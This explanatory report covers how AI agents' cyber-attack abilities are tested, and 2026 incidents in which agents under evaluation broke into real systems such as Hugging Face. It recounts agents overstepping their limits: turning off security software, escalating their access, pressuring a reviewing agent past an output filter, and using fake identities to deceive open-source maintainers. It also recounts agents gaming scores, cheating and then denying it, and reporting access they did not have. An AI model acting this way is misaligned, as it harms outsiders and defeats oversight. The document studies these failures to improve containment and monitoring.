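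Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre uses a slightly shorter lag of four to six months, and expects open models comparable to the Astra models during 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so his lag would put a comparable open model between mid-March and mid-May 2027. But AISI measured the lag on models released before the Astra generation, and open-weight developers might need longer to reproduce the kind of original research that solved Zero Energy.

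### Medium-complexity intrusions

Unrestricted, the strongest closed models can probably complete many medium-complexity intrusions once they are inside a network. The most direct evidence comes from The Last Ones, which the newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs. Zero Energy adds indirect evidence. It is above medium complexity because it required new research, and the Astra models solved it every time they could finish a run, so they would probably succeed often on easier networks too.

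That inference could fail for a particular network. The first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones three times, yet on Cooling Tower it got stuck in the section with ordinary office computers, where the work should have been familiar. A model's success on one range doesn't guarantee that it can handle every routine obstacle on another. Results on many different networks of medium difficulty would be better evidence than a perfect score on one hard network.

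The absence of defenders in a test matters less at this level than for harder attacks. A medium-complexity target, by definition, has nobody watching for intruders, so a test without a security team is close to the conditions an agent would face. Many small firms may be targets of this kind. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

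For the heating firm, these results apply mainly to what the agent does after it gets into the supplier portal, from finding credentials to reaching the customer database. The Last Ones and Zero Energy both test these kinds of steps, and the firm's systems are probably less secure than those in Zero Energy. The results are weaker evidence of how the agent would choose the portal and break into it from outside, because the agents in both ranges started with access to internal systems.

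The man's chances also depend on which model he can get. He might reach the customer database for a few hundred dollars with an unrestricted Astra model, but he would more likely need several attempts or some knowledge of the firm's weaknesses with an open-weight model from mid-2026. Even a successful run on either range would not test his whole plan. The Last Ones ends with stolen data and Zero Energy with administrative control, and neither requires the agent to email the firm's customers or publish their records.

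## How are sending emails and publishing information tested?

Most cyber ranges end before an agent has any reason to email a customer or publish a record. Zero Energy, The Last Ones, AgentCyberRange and RangeFactory all score how far an agent gets inside a network, and none separately scores emails or publication. In a similar test that AISI ran in July 2026, the agents had permission to attack certain simulated networks and retrieve a flag, according to OpenAI.

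One likely reason is that a program can easily check a password or a flag, while an email has no single correct answer. To grade one, a tester has to look at who received it and what it claimed, then decide whether the recipient would have believed it. Ending the test inside the network also keeps it from reaching outsiders.

These tests also involve no emails at the start. AISI's ranges begin inside the network, so the agent never has to trick an employee into giving away a password, and its score doesn't measure how well it can deceive people.

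CyScenarioBench is a partial exception because it includes simulated employees, but deceiving an employee to get further into a network is different from writing to the firm's customers afterwards. According to its page of post summaries, AISI has also developed a way to measure how text-based models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. That is closer to the emails in the heating firm's case, but it measures a model's help to a criminal, whereas the intruder's agent sends the emails itself.

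### What a sealed test can record

Testers could include sending emails and publishing information in a range without connecting it to the outside world. A sealed copy of the heating firm would need a simulated mail server, simulated recipients and a simulated public website.

The mail server would accept messages as usual but deliver nothing outside the range. It would record each message's text, its recipients, the account that sent it and the name shown as the sender. Testers could then check whether an agent sent a false payment request or only drafted it, and whether it wrote to one supplier or to 400 customers.

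To test publication, the testers would fill the customer database with invented people and put a unique marker in each record, such as a street name that exists nowhere else. The agent has published a record if its marker appears on a page of the mock website that anyone can open without a password, but has only stolen it if the marker appears just on a machine the agent controls. The check also has to catch records that the agent might summarise or post as an image, which a search for exact copies would miss.

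Testers need to decide in advance which accounts the agent may use, whom it may contact and what it may share, then compare each action with those limits. Counting messages is not enough, because some are legitimate. For example, a supplier's agent is doing its job when it asks the accounts department why the portal rejected an invoice, but not when it approves the payment from an employee's mailbox.

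| Action | What a sealed test can record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | The account, the name on the message, the recipients and the text | Whether a real person would believe it, or a commercial spam filter would stop it |
| Keeping up a deception | The agent's replies over several messages | Whether real people would respond as the simulated ones do |
| Publishing records | Which records appeared and who could open the page | How many people would copy them before the site took them down |

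Simulated recipients are the hardest part to build. A script that clicks every link makes any email look effective. A language model playing a supplier can read the email and answer it, but how easily it falls for a trick depends on its training and instructions, so testers could double an agent's success rate just by making the recipients more trusting. Simulated recipients are still useful for comparing agents under the same conditions or checking whether an agent can keep a false story consistent, but testers can't use them to estimate how many of the firm's real suppliers would pay.

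A sealed test is more informative about publishing information than about sending emails. An agent can expose a record by putting it on a public page without anyone else's cooperation, whereas an email usually does its main damage only if somebody believes it.

### Whether a real person would be deceived

Researchers have to test an agent's emails on people to find out whether people would believe them. These studies concern phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get someone to reveal a password, open a harmful file or make a payment. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person or group.

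The older studies used models that are now well out of date. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes one in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated messages for 600 members of the British Parliament. That study covered choosing targets and writing messages. It is evidence that a model could produce personalised emails in bulk, but not that the politicians would have fallen for them.

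Another study, which involved 9,000 people at a large university, used lateral spear phishing, in which the message comes from within the recipient's own organisation. The AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals. This study is closer to the heating firm's case, because the agent there writes from an employee's real mailbox and some recipients already trust her.

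The finding that the AI was "as effective" as communications professionals does not show how many people an attacker would deceive, because both might fool 2 per cent of recipients or 40 per cent. Communications professionals may also be better or worse at deceiving people than experienced fraudsters. Still, the study suggests that even older models could replace a skilled writer.

Small differences in click rates, the share of recipients who click on a link in the message, are also hard to detect. Suppose 10 per cent of people click on a professional's email and 12 per cent click on an AI's. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

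n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the AI's rate were 20 per cent, the study would need only about 200 people per group. A study with a hundred participants could show that AI emails work far better than crude ones, but it would probably miss a two-percentage-point advantage over a professional. That advantage would give an attacker who sends 1,000 emails about 20 extra clicks.

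A newer study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), avoids sending deceptive emails to unsuspecting people. An ethics board approved the experiment, in which one group read three AI-written spear-phishing emails and another read three real ones from a collection run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Each group also read two harmless emails, and the researchers randomised the order. They wanted to know whether the AI-written emails seemed less suspicious than the real ones, and how participants rated their quality.

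The researchers chose this design because testing the emails on their intended recipients would raise serious ethical concerns. However, a rating is a weaker measure than a click, because someone asked to judge an email is paying attention to it, while an employee with 60 unread messages may not be. Personalisation is also hard to judge for someone else. An email about a supplier's recent holiday may look only plausible to a stranger, but the supplier may trust it because it mentions something only a friend would know.

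The result also depends on which emails the AI's are compared with. A collection of known phishing emails probably contains few of the most successful ones, because people don't report messages they never recognised as fraudulent. An AI's emails could therefore be more convincing than those in the collection without being more convincing than the best criminals' emails.

Researchers are paying more attention to personalisation. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) evaluates personalised pretexts, the invented reasons an email gives for getting in touch, and cites a large-scale study of personalised phishing from the 2026 USENIX Security conference. An agent inside the employee's mailbox could read her past conversations with each supplier, which would give it better material than a public profile. Tests that use emails written from public information may understate what the agent could do at the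 heating firm.

Researchers can test phishing detection software without deceiving anyone. One dataset for this purpose, SpearMail, contains 14,672 AI-written emails based on 681 public profiles, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*. A detector's score on such a dataset measures how often it catches the emails, but not what people would do with the ones it misses.

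### Office tasks that turned into attacks

In these phishing studies, a researcher decides to produce a deceptive email. To learn whether an agent would attack on its own initiative, testers have to give it an ordinary job and see what it does when something goes wrong.

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes three such tests in the simulated network of a fictional company, MegaCorp. The agents had to find information in an internal wiki, download files to a backup server, or turn technical documents into social media posts. Their instructions did not mention security or hacking but did encourage the agents to complete the task.

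In the wiki test, a lead agent sent an assistant agent to fetch a document it had no permission to open. The lead agent refused to accept this as a reason for failure. Under growing pressure, the assistant found a weakness in the wiki, gave itself administrator access and retrieved the document. In the backup test, security software blocked a download because the file was malicious. The agent found an administrator's password, turned off the protection and completed the download.

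The social media test is the most relevant to publication. One agent wrote the post and another reviewed it, and the source documents contained passwords. A malicious user asked for a post that included them. A filter on outgoing material blocked the first draft, and the reviewer also objected. The writer replied that management had approved the content and that failure would cost the company money. The reviewer gave in, and the agents got a password into the post despite the filter.

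Irregular says no one asked the agents to hack and that the tests involved no adversarial prompting. This fairly describes the wiki and backup tests, but it is less accurate for the social media test, where a user with bad intentions asked for the passwords. Leaking the password was therefore misuse by the user, made worse by two agents that should have refused. The agents did choose on their own to persuade a colleague and to get past the filter.

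Irregular reports offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which could mean one run in three or one in 20. A company deciding whether to use such an agent would need to know the actual rate. The tests are still good evidence that this behaviour can arise from common instructions and tools, because Irregular based its instructions on ones that developers often use.

Irregular suggests four contributing factors: freedom to run any code, instructions that urge persistence, obstacles that resemble a security puzzle, and agents that encourage each other to continue. Testers could isolate the effect of each by repeating the same task and changing one factor at a time. At the heating firm, for example, they could tell half of the supplier's agents to keep trying until the invoice goes through and the other half to stop and report any problem. If the first group entered the employee's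 mailbox and the second did not, the supplier could greatly reduce the risk by rewriting one sentence of the agents' instructions.

### The simulated supply-chain attack

AISI has tested a case in which an agent could deceive people and post false statements to get what it needed. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder puts malicious code into software that other people use, so that the code reaches them through a source they trust. Many programs depend on open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers review changes that strangers propose. An attacker may therefore have to persuade a maintainer to accept the malicious code.

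Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a test in which AISI gave agents hard security challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve. The environment appeared to have internet access by accident. Other AI models simulated the result of every tool call, including the open source maintainers' responses, so nothing the agents wrote could reach a real person or project.

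The simulating models can invent whatever website or person the agent looks for, so AISI does not have to predict which ones it will need and build them in advance. But an invented internet can contain contradictions, and an agent that notices them may realise it is in a test.

In a later evaluation of this kind, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers. Astra created false identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing correct security reviews.

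Posting such a comment takes no hacking skill, but it could persuade a maintainer to ignore an accurate warning. A test that recorded only whether the malicious code was accepted would miss runs in which the agent posted the comments but the maintainer rejected the code.

The figures for completed attacks depend on both a model's ability and its propensity to attack. A less capable model might try just as often but fail to get its code accepted. Ability cannot explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the two older models. But the 29.2 and 6.3 per cent figures alone do not show that Astra is more than four times as inclined to attack.

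Instructions had a large effect. In an earlier evaluation described by Gooding, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not specify whether it could use the internet. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, the figure fell to 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent). In the later evaluation, AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

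A clear prohibition therefore prevents most of these attacks but not all. The 95 per cent interval for 2 of 500 is about 0.05 to 1.4 per cent, so 10,000 similar runs might produce 5 to 140 attacks. That would be serious if the targets were real, although few ordinary tasks are as hard as these or give an agent the same incentive to attack.

Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In the earlier evaluation, AISI examined runs chosen as more likely to produce violations. Astra tried to ask for permission in 81 per cent of them, and in 27 per cent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

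A contractor who got this reply from an office autoresponder would hardly take it as permission to deceive strangers, although it was ambiguous and could be read as leaving the decision to the agent. A test should therefore record what an agent does after it asks, because giving credit for the question alone would make Astra look safer than it was.

OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, built after the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Gooding gives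 the totals as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

The results can all be correct, because a model may respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another. OpenAI designed its evaluation using lessons from the Hugging Face incident, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of failure without learning to leave open-source maintainers alone. AISI's result is more useful as a warning about models deceiving outsiders, while the coding tasks are probably a better guide to how models behave in everyday work.

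The main weakness of this evidence is that Astra often recognised that AISI's environment might be simulated. It may have attacked because it thought no one could be hurt, and might behave better in a real environment. It may also have held back in some runs because it suspected a test. AISI points out that other models have taken unauthorised actions in real environments after wrongly concluding that they were simulated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that agents have also sent deceptive emails that reached real people during tests, so the behaviour is not confined to simulations.

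### What a single pass rate hides

Suppose testers run the man's agent 100 times on a sealed copy of the heating firm. They tell it to get the customer records, email the firm's customers and suppliers in the employee's name, and publish the records. All the figures here are invented. The agent gains access to the mailbox and the database in 60 per cent of runs. It sends at least one email in 80 per cent of those runs, and publishes the records in 50 per cent of the runs in which it has sent an email. The rate for the full chain is:

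0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.24, or 24 per cent

The second and third figures each apply only to runs that completed the previous step. The agent sends emails in 48 per cent of all 100 runs.

| How far the run got | Runs | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 40 | An attempted break-in |
| Access only | 12 | An intrusion to investigate and perhaps stolen records |
| Access and emails | 24 | The same, plus false messages to customers and suppliers |
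| Access, emails and publication | 24 | All of this, plus customer records on a public website |

A test that reported only the full chain would give the agent a pass rate of 24 per cent and count the other 76 runs as failures. But the agent broke in during 36 of those runs, and in 24 of those 36 it also sent false emails. A range that ended at the database would give a pass rate of 60 per cent and would not measure what the agent did next.

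A different agent might gain access in only 24 runs but send the emails and publish the records in all of them. Its pass rate would also be 24 per cent, even though the man's agent breaks in two and a half times as often and sends false emails in twice as many runs. Repairing the portal might stop most attacks by either agent, but better checks on outgoing email would make a bigger difference against the man's agent.

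The chain can also miss some publications. An agent can post the records without emailing anyone first, so it might publish them in some of the 12 runs listed as "access only". If it did so in six of them, it would have published the records in 30 runs, not 24. Testers should therefore report the total for each action as well as the rate for the full sequence.

Fewer runs reach the later steps, so there is also less data on them. With 100 runs, the publication rate of 50 per cent is based on the 48 that reached the emails, and its 95 per cent interval is about 35 to 65 per cent. With ten runs, perhaps five would reach the emails. If the agent published the records in two of those five, the interval would be 5 to 85 per cent, which is too wide to be much use.

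Testers could get more data by starting some runs with the mailbox open and the customer records already copied. This would take fewer resources than repeating the whole intrusion, but the agent might behave differently. Its context would contain no record of a break-in, so it might reasonably treat its access as authorized.

The rates also do not show why a run stopped. In the 24 runs where the agent sent emails but published nothing, it might have refused to post the records, failed to use the website or run out of tokens. A larger token budget would help only in the last case. If the agent refused, the testers could check whether it still refused when the man reworded his request.

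An agent can also pass a test while behaving badly. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of AISI's cyber test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. An agent at the simulated heating firm might publish the right records but email people who were not on the testers' list. The testers would have to find this in the mail server's logs, because the models in AISI's tests often failed to admit cheating when questioned afterwards.

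## How can such tests be run without harming outsiders?

Testers can protect outsiders by cutting agents off from the internet, telling them exactly what they may touch, and having someone watch each run with the power to stop it. In 2026, several leading testers lacked at least one of these precautions. Between April and July, agents under test broke into real organisations' systems and tried to deceive real people, although nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test.

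### AISI's July test

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to OpenAI, AISI told the agents to act as security experts, take over three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. AISI also gave the agents live internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, but the instructions did not cover how they could use that access.

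AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). These rates are hard to interpret because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Sol reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

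In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words related to the test and found an open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the task. It proposed malicious code to the project, then created a second identity to pose as an independent reviewer and recommend the code. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes AISI's technical paper on his blog, reports that the agent also emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names.

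A human maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them.

AISI itself noticed the problem on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the monitoring covered AISI's systems in general, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

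### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to turn a specified software weakness into a working attack and retrieve a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in early July and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Some got out through previously unknown flaws in a shared software service.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what the agents did next in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had set up themselves, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. Those 700 were a small share of all the agents OpenAI started, at most about 3.5 per cent if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

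OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's more specific explanation is that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

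The agents got in by exploiting weaknesses in Hugging Face's dataset-processing system and using login credentials that the company's users had exposed publicly. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of that system's server instances, gained administrator-level access to a group of servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from the first server instance to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The intrusion is better evidence about first entry than AISI's ranges provide, because the agents started outside a real company's network. But hundreds of agents were sharing what they found, so it does not show what one agent could do alone.

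Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's online summary of the company's report. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack may have been fading when Hugging Face cut off access, because many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about separate activity on its own systems.

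OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the responders on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later. METR looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so it did not independently check how OpenAI handled these warnings.

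### Anthropic's review of past runs

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

All six runs used test environments from Irregular. The instructions told the model to break into another machine and retrieve a flag, and said that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the environments did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

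Four of the runs involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real website and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. A range based on the heating firm could have the same problem if its builders chose a name that a real heating firm already used.

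In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get into more of that firm's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

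The earliest runs dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had detected anything. The registry's security systems removed the malicious package, and the research model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real, but nothing similar interrupted Opus 4.7. Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and identified all three incidents by the next day.

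Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is weak evidence of how Claude would behave if it came across a real target, because in most of the runs the model may have had no reason to look beyond the simulated network.

Other developers had the same problem with Irregular's environments. OpenAI reports that one of its models broke into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a model from Meta also compromised an outside organisation. According to CyberScoop, Irregular acknowledged that it had unintentionally made internet access available. The Record notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents, so the known cases are best treated as a minimum.

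### What went wrong

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Closed, but not securely | Open by mistake |
| Solvability of the task | Some instructions wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | In two of three incidents, the agent had trouble reaching the simulated target |
| Live monitoring | None specific to the evaluation | Some alerts, but staff let the tests continue | None in real time |
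| Stated limits | A list of targets, but no rules for using the internet | Short, generic instructions | No limit on where to look for the flag |

The agents needed a route to the internet in every case, but having one doesn't fully explain what happened. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, because they had internet access and AISI had turned off the cyber classifiers. But five other models had the same access in 44 of AISI's runs and took no unsanctioned action, perhaps because they were less capable or less persistent.

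The evidence is better for tasks that seem unsolvable. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved make up 22 per cent of the set, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)). Reasoning time may explain some of this difference, since OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned. Agents can also go outside the test when a task is solvable, as some of AISI's did even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it as AISI intended.

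OpenAI traced part of the problem to training, which rewards a model for completing tasks and makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs for the model that drove the Hugging Face attack. Fixing ExploitGym would not remove behavior the model had already learned, which could reappear in other tests.

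### Whether the agents thought it was an exercise

Anthropic explains the incidents by saying that its models mostly believed they were still inside a simulation. This is plausible because their instructions described the environment as a simulation and test networks often include realistic details. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend).

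The models' own written reasoning weakens this explanation. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company's system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. That date might seem odd to a model whose training data ends earlier, but it was weak grounds for publishing malware. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5's behaviour was less than ideal whatever the model believed.

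A mistaken belief that the target was simulated explains even less of the Hugging Face case. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. They also hoped to learn how a real scoring program worked, and would have had little reason to look for this on Hugging Face's servers if they thought the servers were simulated. One of the company's employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits an agent pursuing a test score, but an agent can knowingly attack a real target without wanting to damage it.

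AISI has mixed evidence and cannot say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In the open-source case, the agent planned to delay the comment from its second identity so that the support would look independent. Someone would do this to deceive a real person, but an agent could also do it to a character in what it believed was a simulation.

The best evidence that an agent's beliefs about its target affect its behaviour comes from Anthropic's research model, which stopped when it identified its target as real. But it had already broken into the company's application, so testers can't rely on agents stopping themselves to protect outsiders. The model was the newest of the three Claude models, so the risk to outsiders might shrink as models improve, though Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

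### Closing off the network

AISI now requires evaluators to justify giving agents internet access, and it is building controls that restrict which connections an agent can make. OpenAI is adding two independent layers of network restrictions around high-risk work, so that a single flaw should not expose outsiders. The incidents at Irregular suggest some simpler precautions. Before a run, evaluators can test whether the agent's machine can reach the internet and check that no fictional company shares its name with a real website.

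A test without internet access may underestimate what an agent could do, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. Testers can reduce this problem by installing common tools in advance. The underestimate may be small for the strongest models, since both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range without internet access. A weaker model might fail on the same range because it couldn't look something up.

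Closing the network reduces realism more when the test involves the outside world, such as how an agent chooses a victim or what it emails to suppliers. Testers then have to simulate the websites and recipients, and the agent may recognise them as fake.

Agents that run at the same time also need separate copies of any service they use. Otherwise they can pass credentials and methods to each other, as they did in both AISI's and OpenAI's tests. Separation keeps the runs independent, which makes the scores more reliable.

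### Setting limits and checking tasks

Clear instructions are among the easiest precautions to take. In AISI's simulated tests, an explicit ban on internet use prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned behaviour. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have used the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were in scope.

But a low rate per run can still lead to an incident when there are many runs. If each run independently has a probability p of going outside the test, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is:

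1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.4 per cent of runs break the ban, as with Astra, the chance of at least one breach is 39 per cent over 122 runs, the number in AISI's July test, and 98 per cent over 1,000 runs. Developers often run far more than 1,000, so instructions can't replace a closed network.

OpenAI found an even larger reduction in preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, where the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the scaffold and instructions of OpenAI's public products. But those products are designed to make a model cautious, so testing it this way might understate what it can do. A rule that protects only outsiders reduces realism much less, because the agent can still attack the simulated target without restriction.

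Making sure that tasks are solvable is harder. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, but this only works when the builders have planted one. Zero Energy had no planted route, so AISI could not have checked it this way. OpenAI could remove the 198 unsolved tasks from ExploitGym, but some of them may be solvable, and those would best show that a new model is more capable than earlier ones.

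Testers could let an agent end a run by reporting that it has found no permitted solution. This would give the agent an acceptable alternative to cheating, although it might give up on a task that it could have solved with more time. Shorter runs would also reduce the risk to outsiders, but they would not show what agents can do in long attacks, so the longest runs need the most secure environments.

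### Watching runs and stopping them

AISI is introducing real-time monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during an evaluation. OpenAI is extending automated checks of its models' reasoning and actions to more of its training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

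OpenAI says in hindsight that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But in June, an alert had led staff to the right evaluation, and they let it continue. The new rule that makes pausing the default when staff are unsure may therefore matter more than the better detection.

Testers can watch a run without making it less realistic, but stopping it can distort the results. They are likely to stop the most persistent agents, which may also be the most capable. If they leave the stopped runs out, they may underestimate the model, so they should report those runs separately.

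Using outside testers adds the risk that the developer and the tester each assume the other has secured the environment. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would review how it and its outside testers agree on a test's scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions. The problem is more urgent because developers share suppliers, and models from three developers reached the internet through Irregular's environments.

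Testers also need to search their old records, because a victim may never notice an intrusion. AISI is auditing its past evaluations, and Anthropic has urged other developers to do the same. These reviews depend on organisations reporting their own failures, so METR has called for independent researchers to investigate what caused such incidents and whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. For the Hugging Face case, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis of about 1,300 run records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the report. In summer 2026, AISI and Anthropic were both discussing METR reviews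 of their own incidents.

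## What have attackers done with AI agents?

Since 2025, criminals and state-backed groups have told AI agents to attack outsiders, an instruction that the agents in AISI's and OpenAI's tests never received. The attackers' agents have broken into real networks with little supervision, but they have also failed often, and some reported successes that never happened.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

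In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to attack about 30 targets, including major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains that the attackers built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People set the objectives and some rough limits, and the model then looked for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through the networks and collected data.

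Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If each target counts as one campaign, 30 targets would have required 120 to 180 decisions. That is little human work for an operation of this size, but it still gave the attackers many chances to stop or redirect it.

It is less clear how many of the 30 targets the group broke into. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that the attack compromised multiple networks, which could mean three or 20. They call it the first documented autonomous cyber attack, but humans made some of the decisions, so it was not fully autonomous in the strict sense.

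The model's false reports also slowed the campaign, because the attackers had to check whether stolen credentials worked. According to Irregular, the model regularly reported access it did not have, or presented public information as an important discovery.

### One instruction and 460 targets

A case from July 2026 had less human involvement and a worse result. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) summarises an analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A man in the Chinese city of Zhuhai gave his agent one instruction and left it to work. When the agent judged its first kind of target unpromising, it compared ten families of software and chose another.

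The agent tried more than 460 targets and compromised none. The man broke into three organisations himself, through a flaw in a different product.

The agent's 460 attempts relied on only two attacks, so they were not independent. If they had been, its true success rate would probably have been below 1 per cent. Both attacks failed because the targets had a safe setting or required a login. If either product had been less secure by default, the agent might have got into many targets at once, so Unit 42 judged that "the margin of failure was narrow".

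### The FBI's alert on ARTEX

Most of the later cases involve ARTEX, a scaffold that coordinates several agents and works with models from many companies. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after attackers misused it, but copies still circulate.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, covers attacks since at least August on banks, governments, energy companies, hospitals and other targets. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding neglected systems, including supplier portals like the heating firm's.

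In several attacks by one group, Storm-0940, the attackers went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours, Microsoft reported, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. This is not a typical time for all ARTEX attacks.

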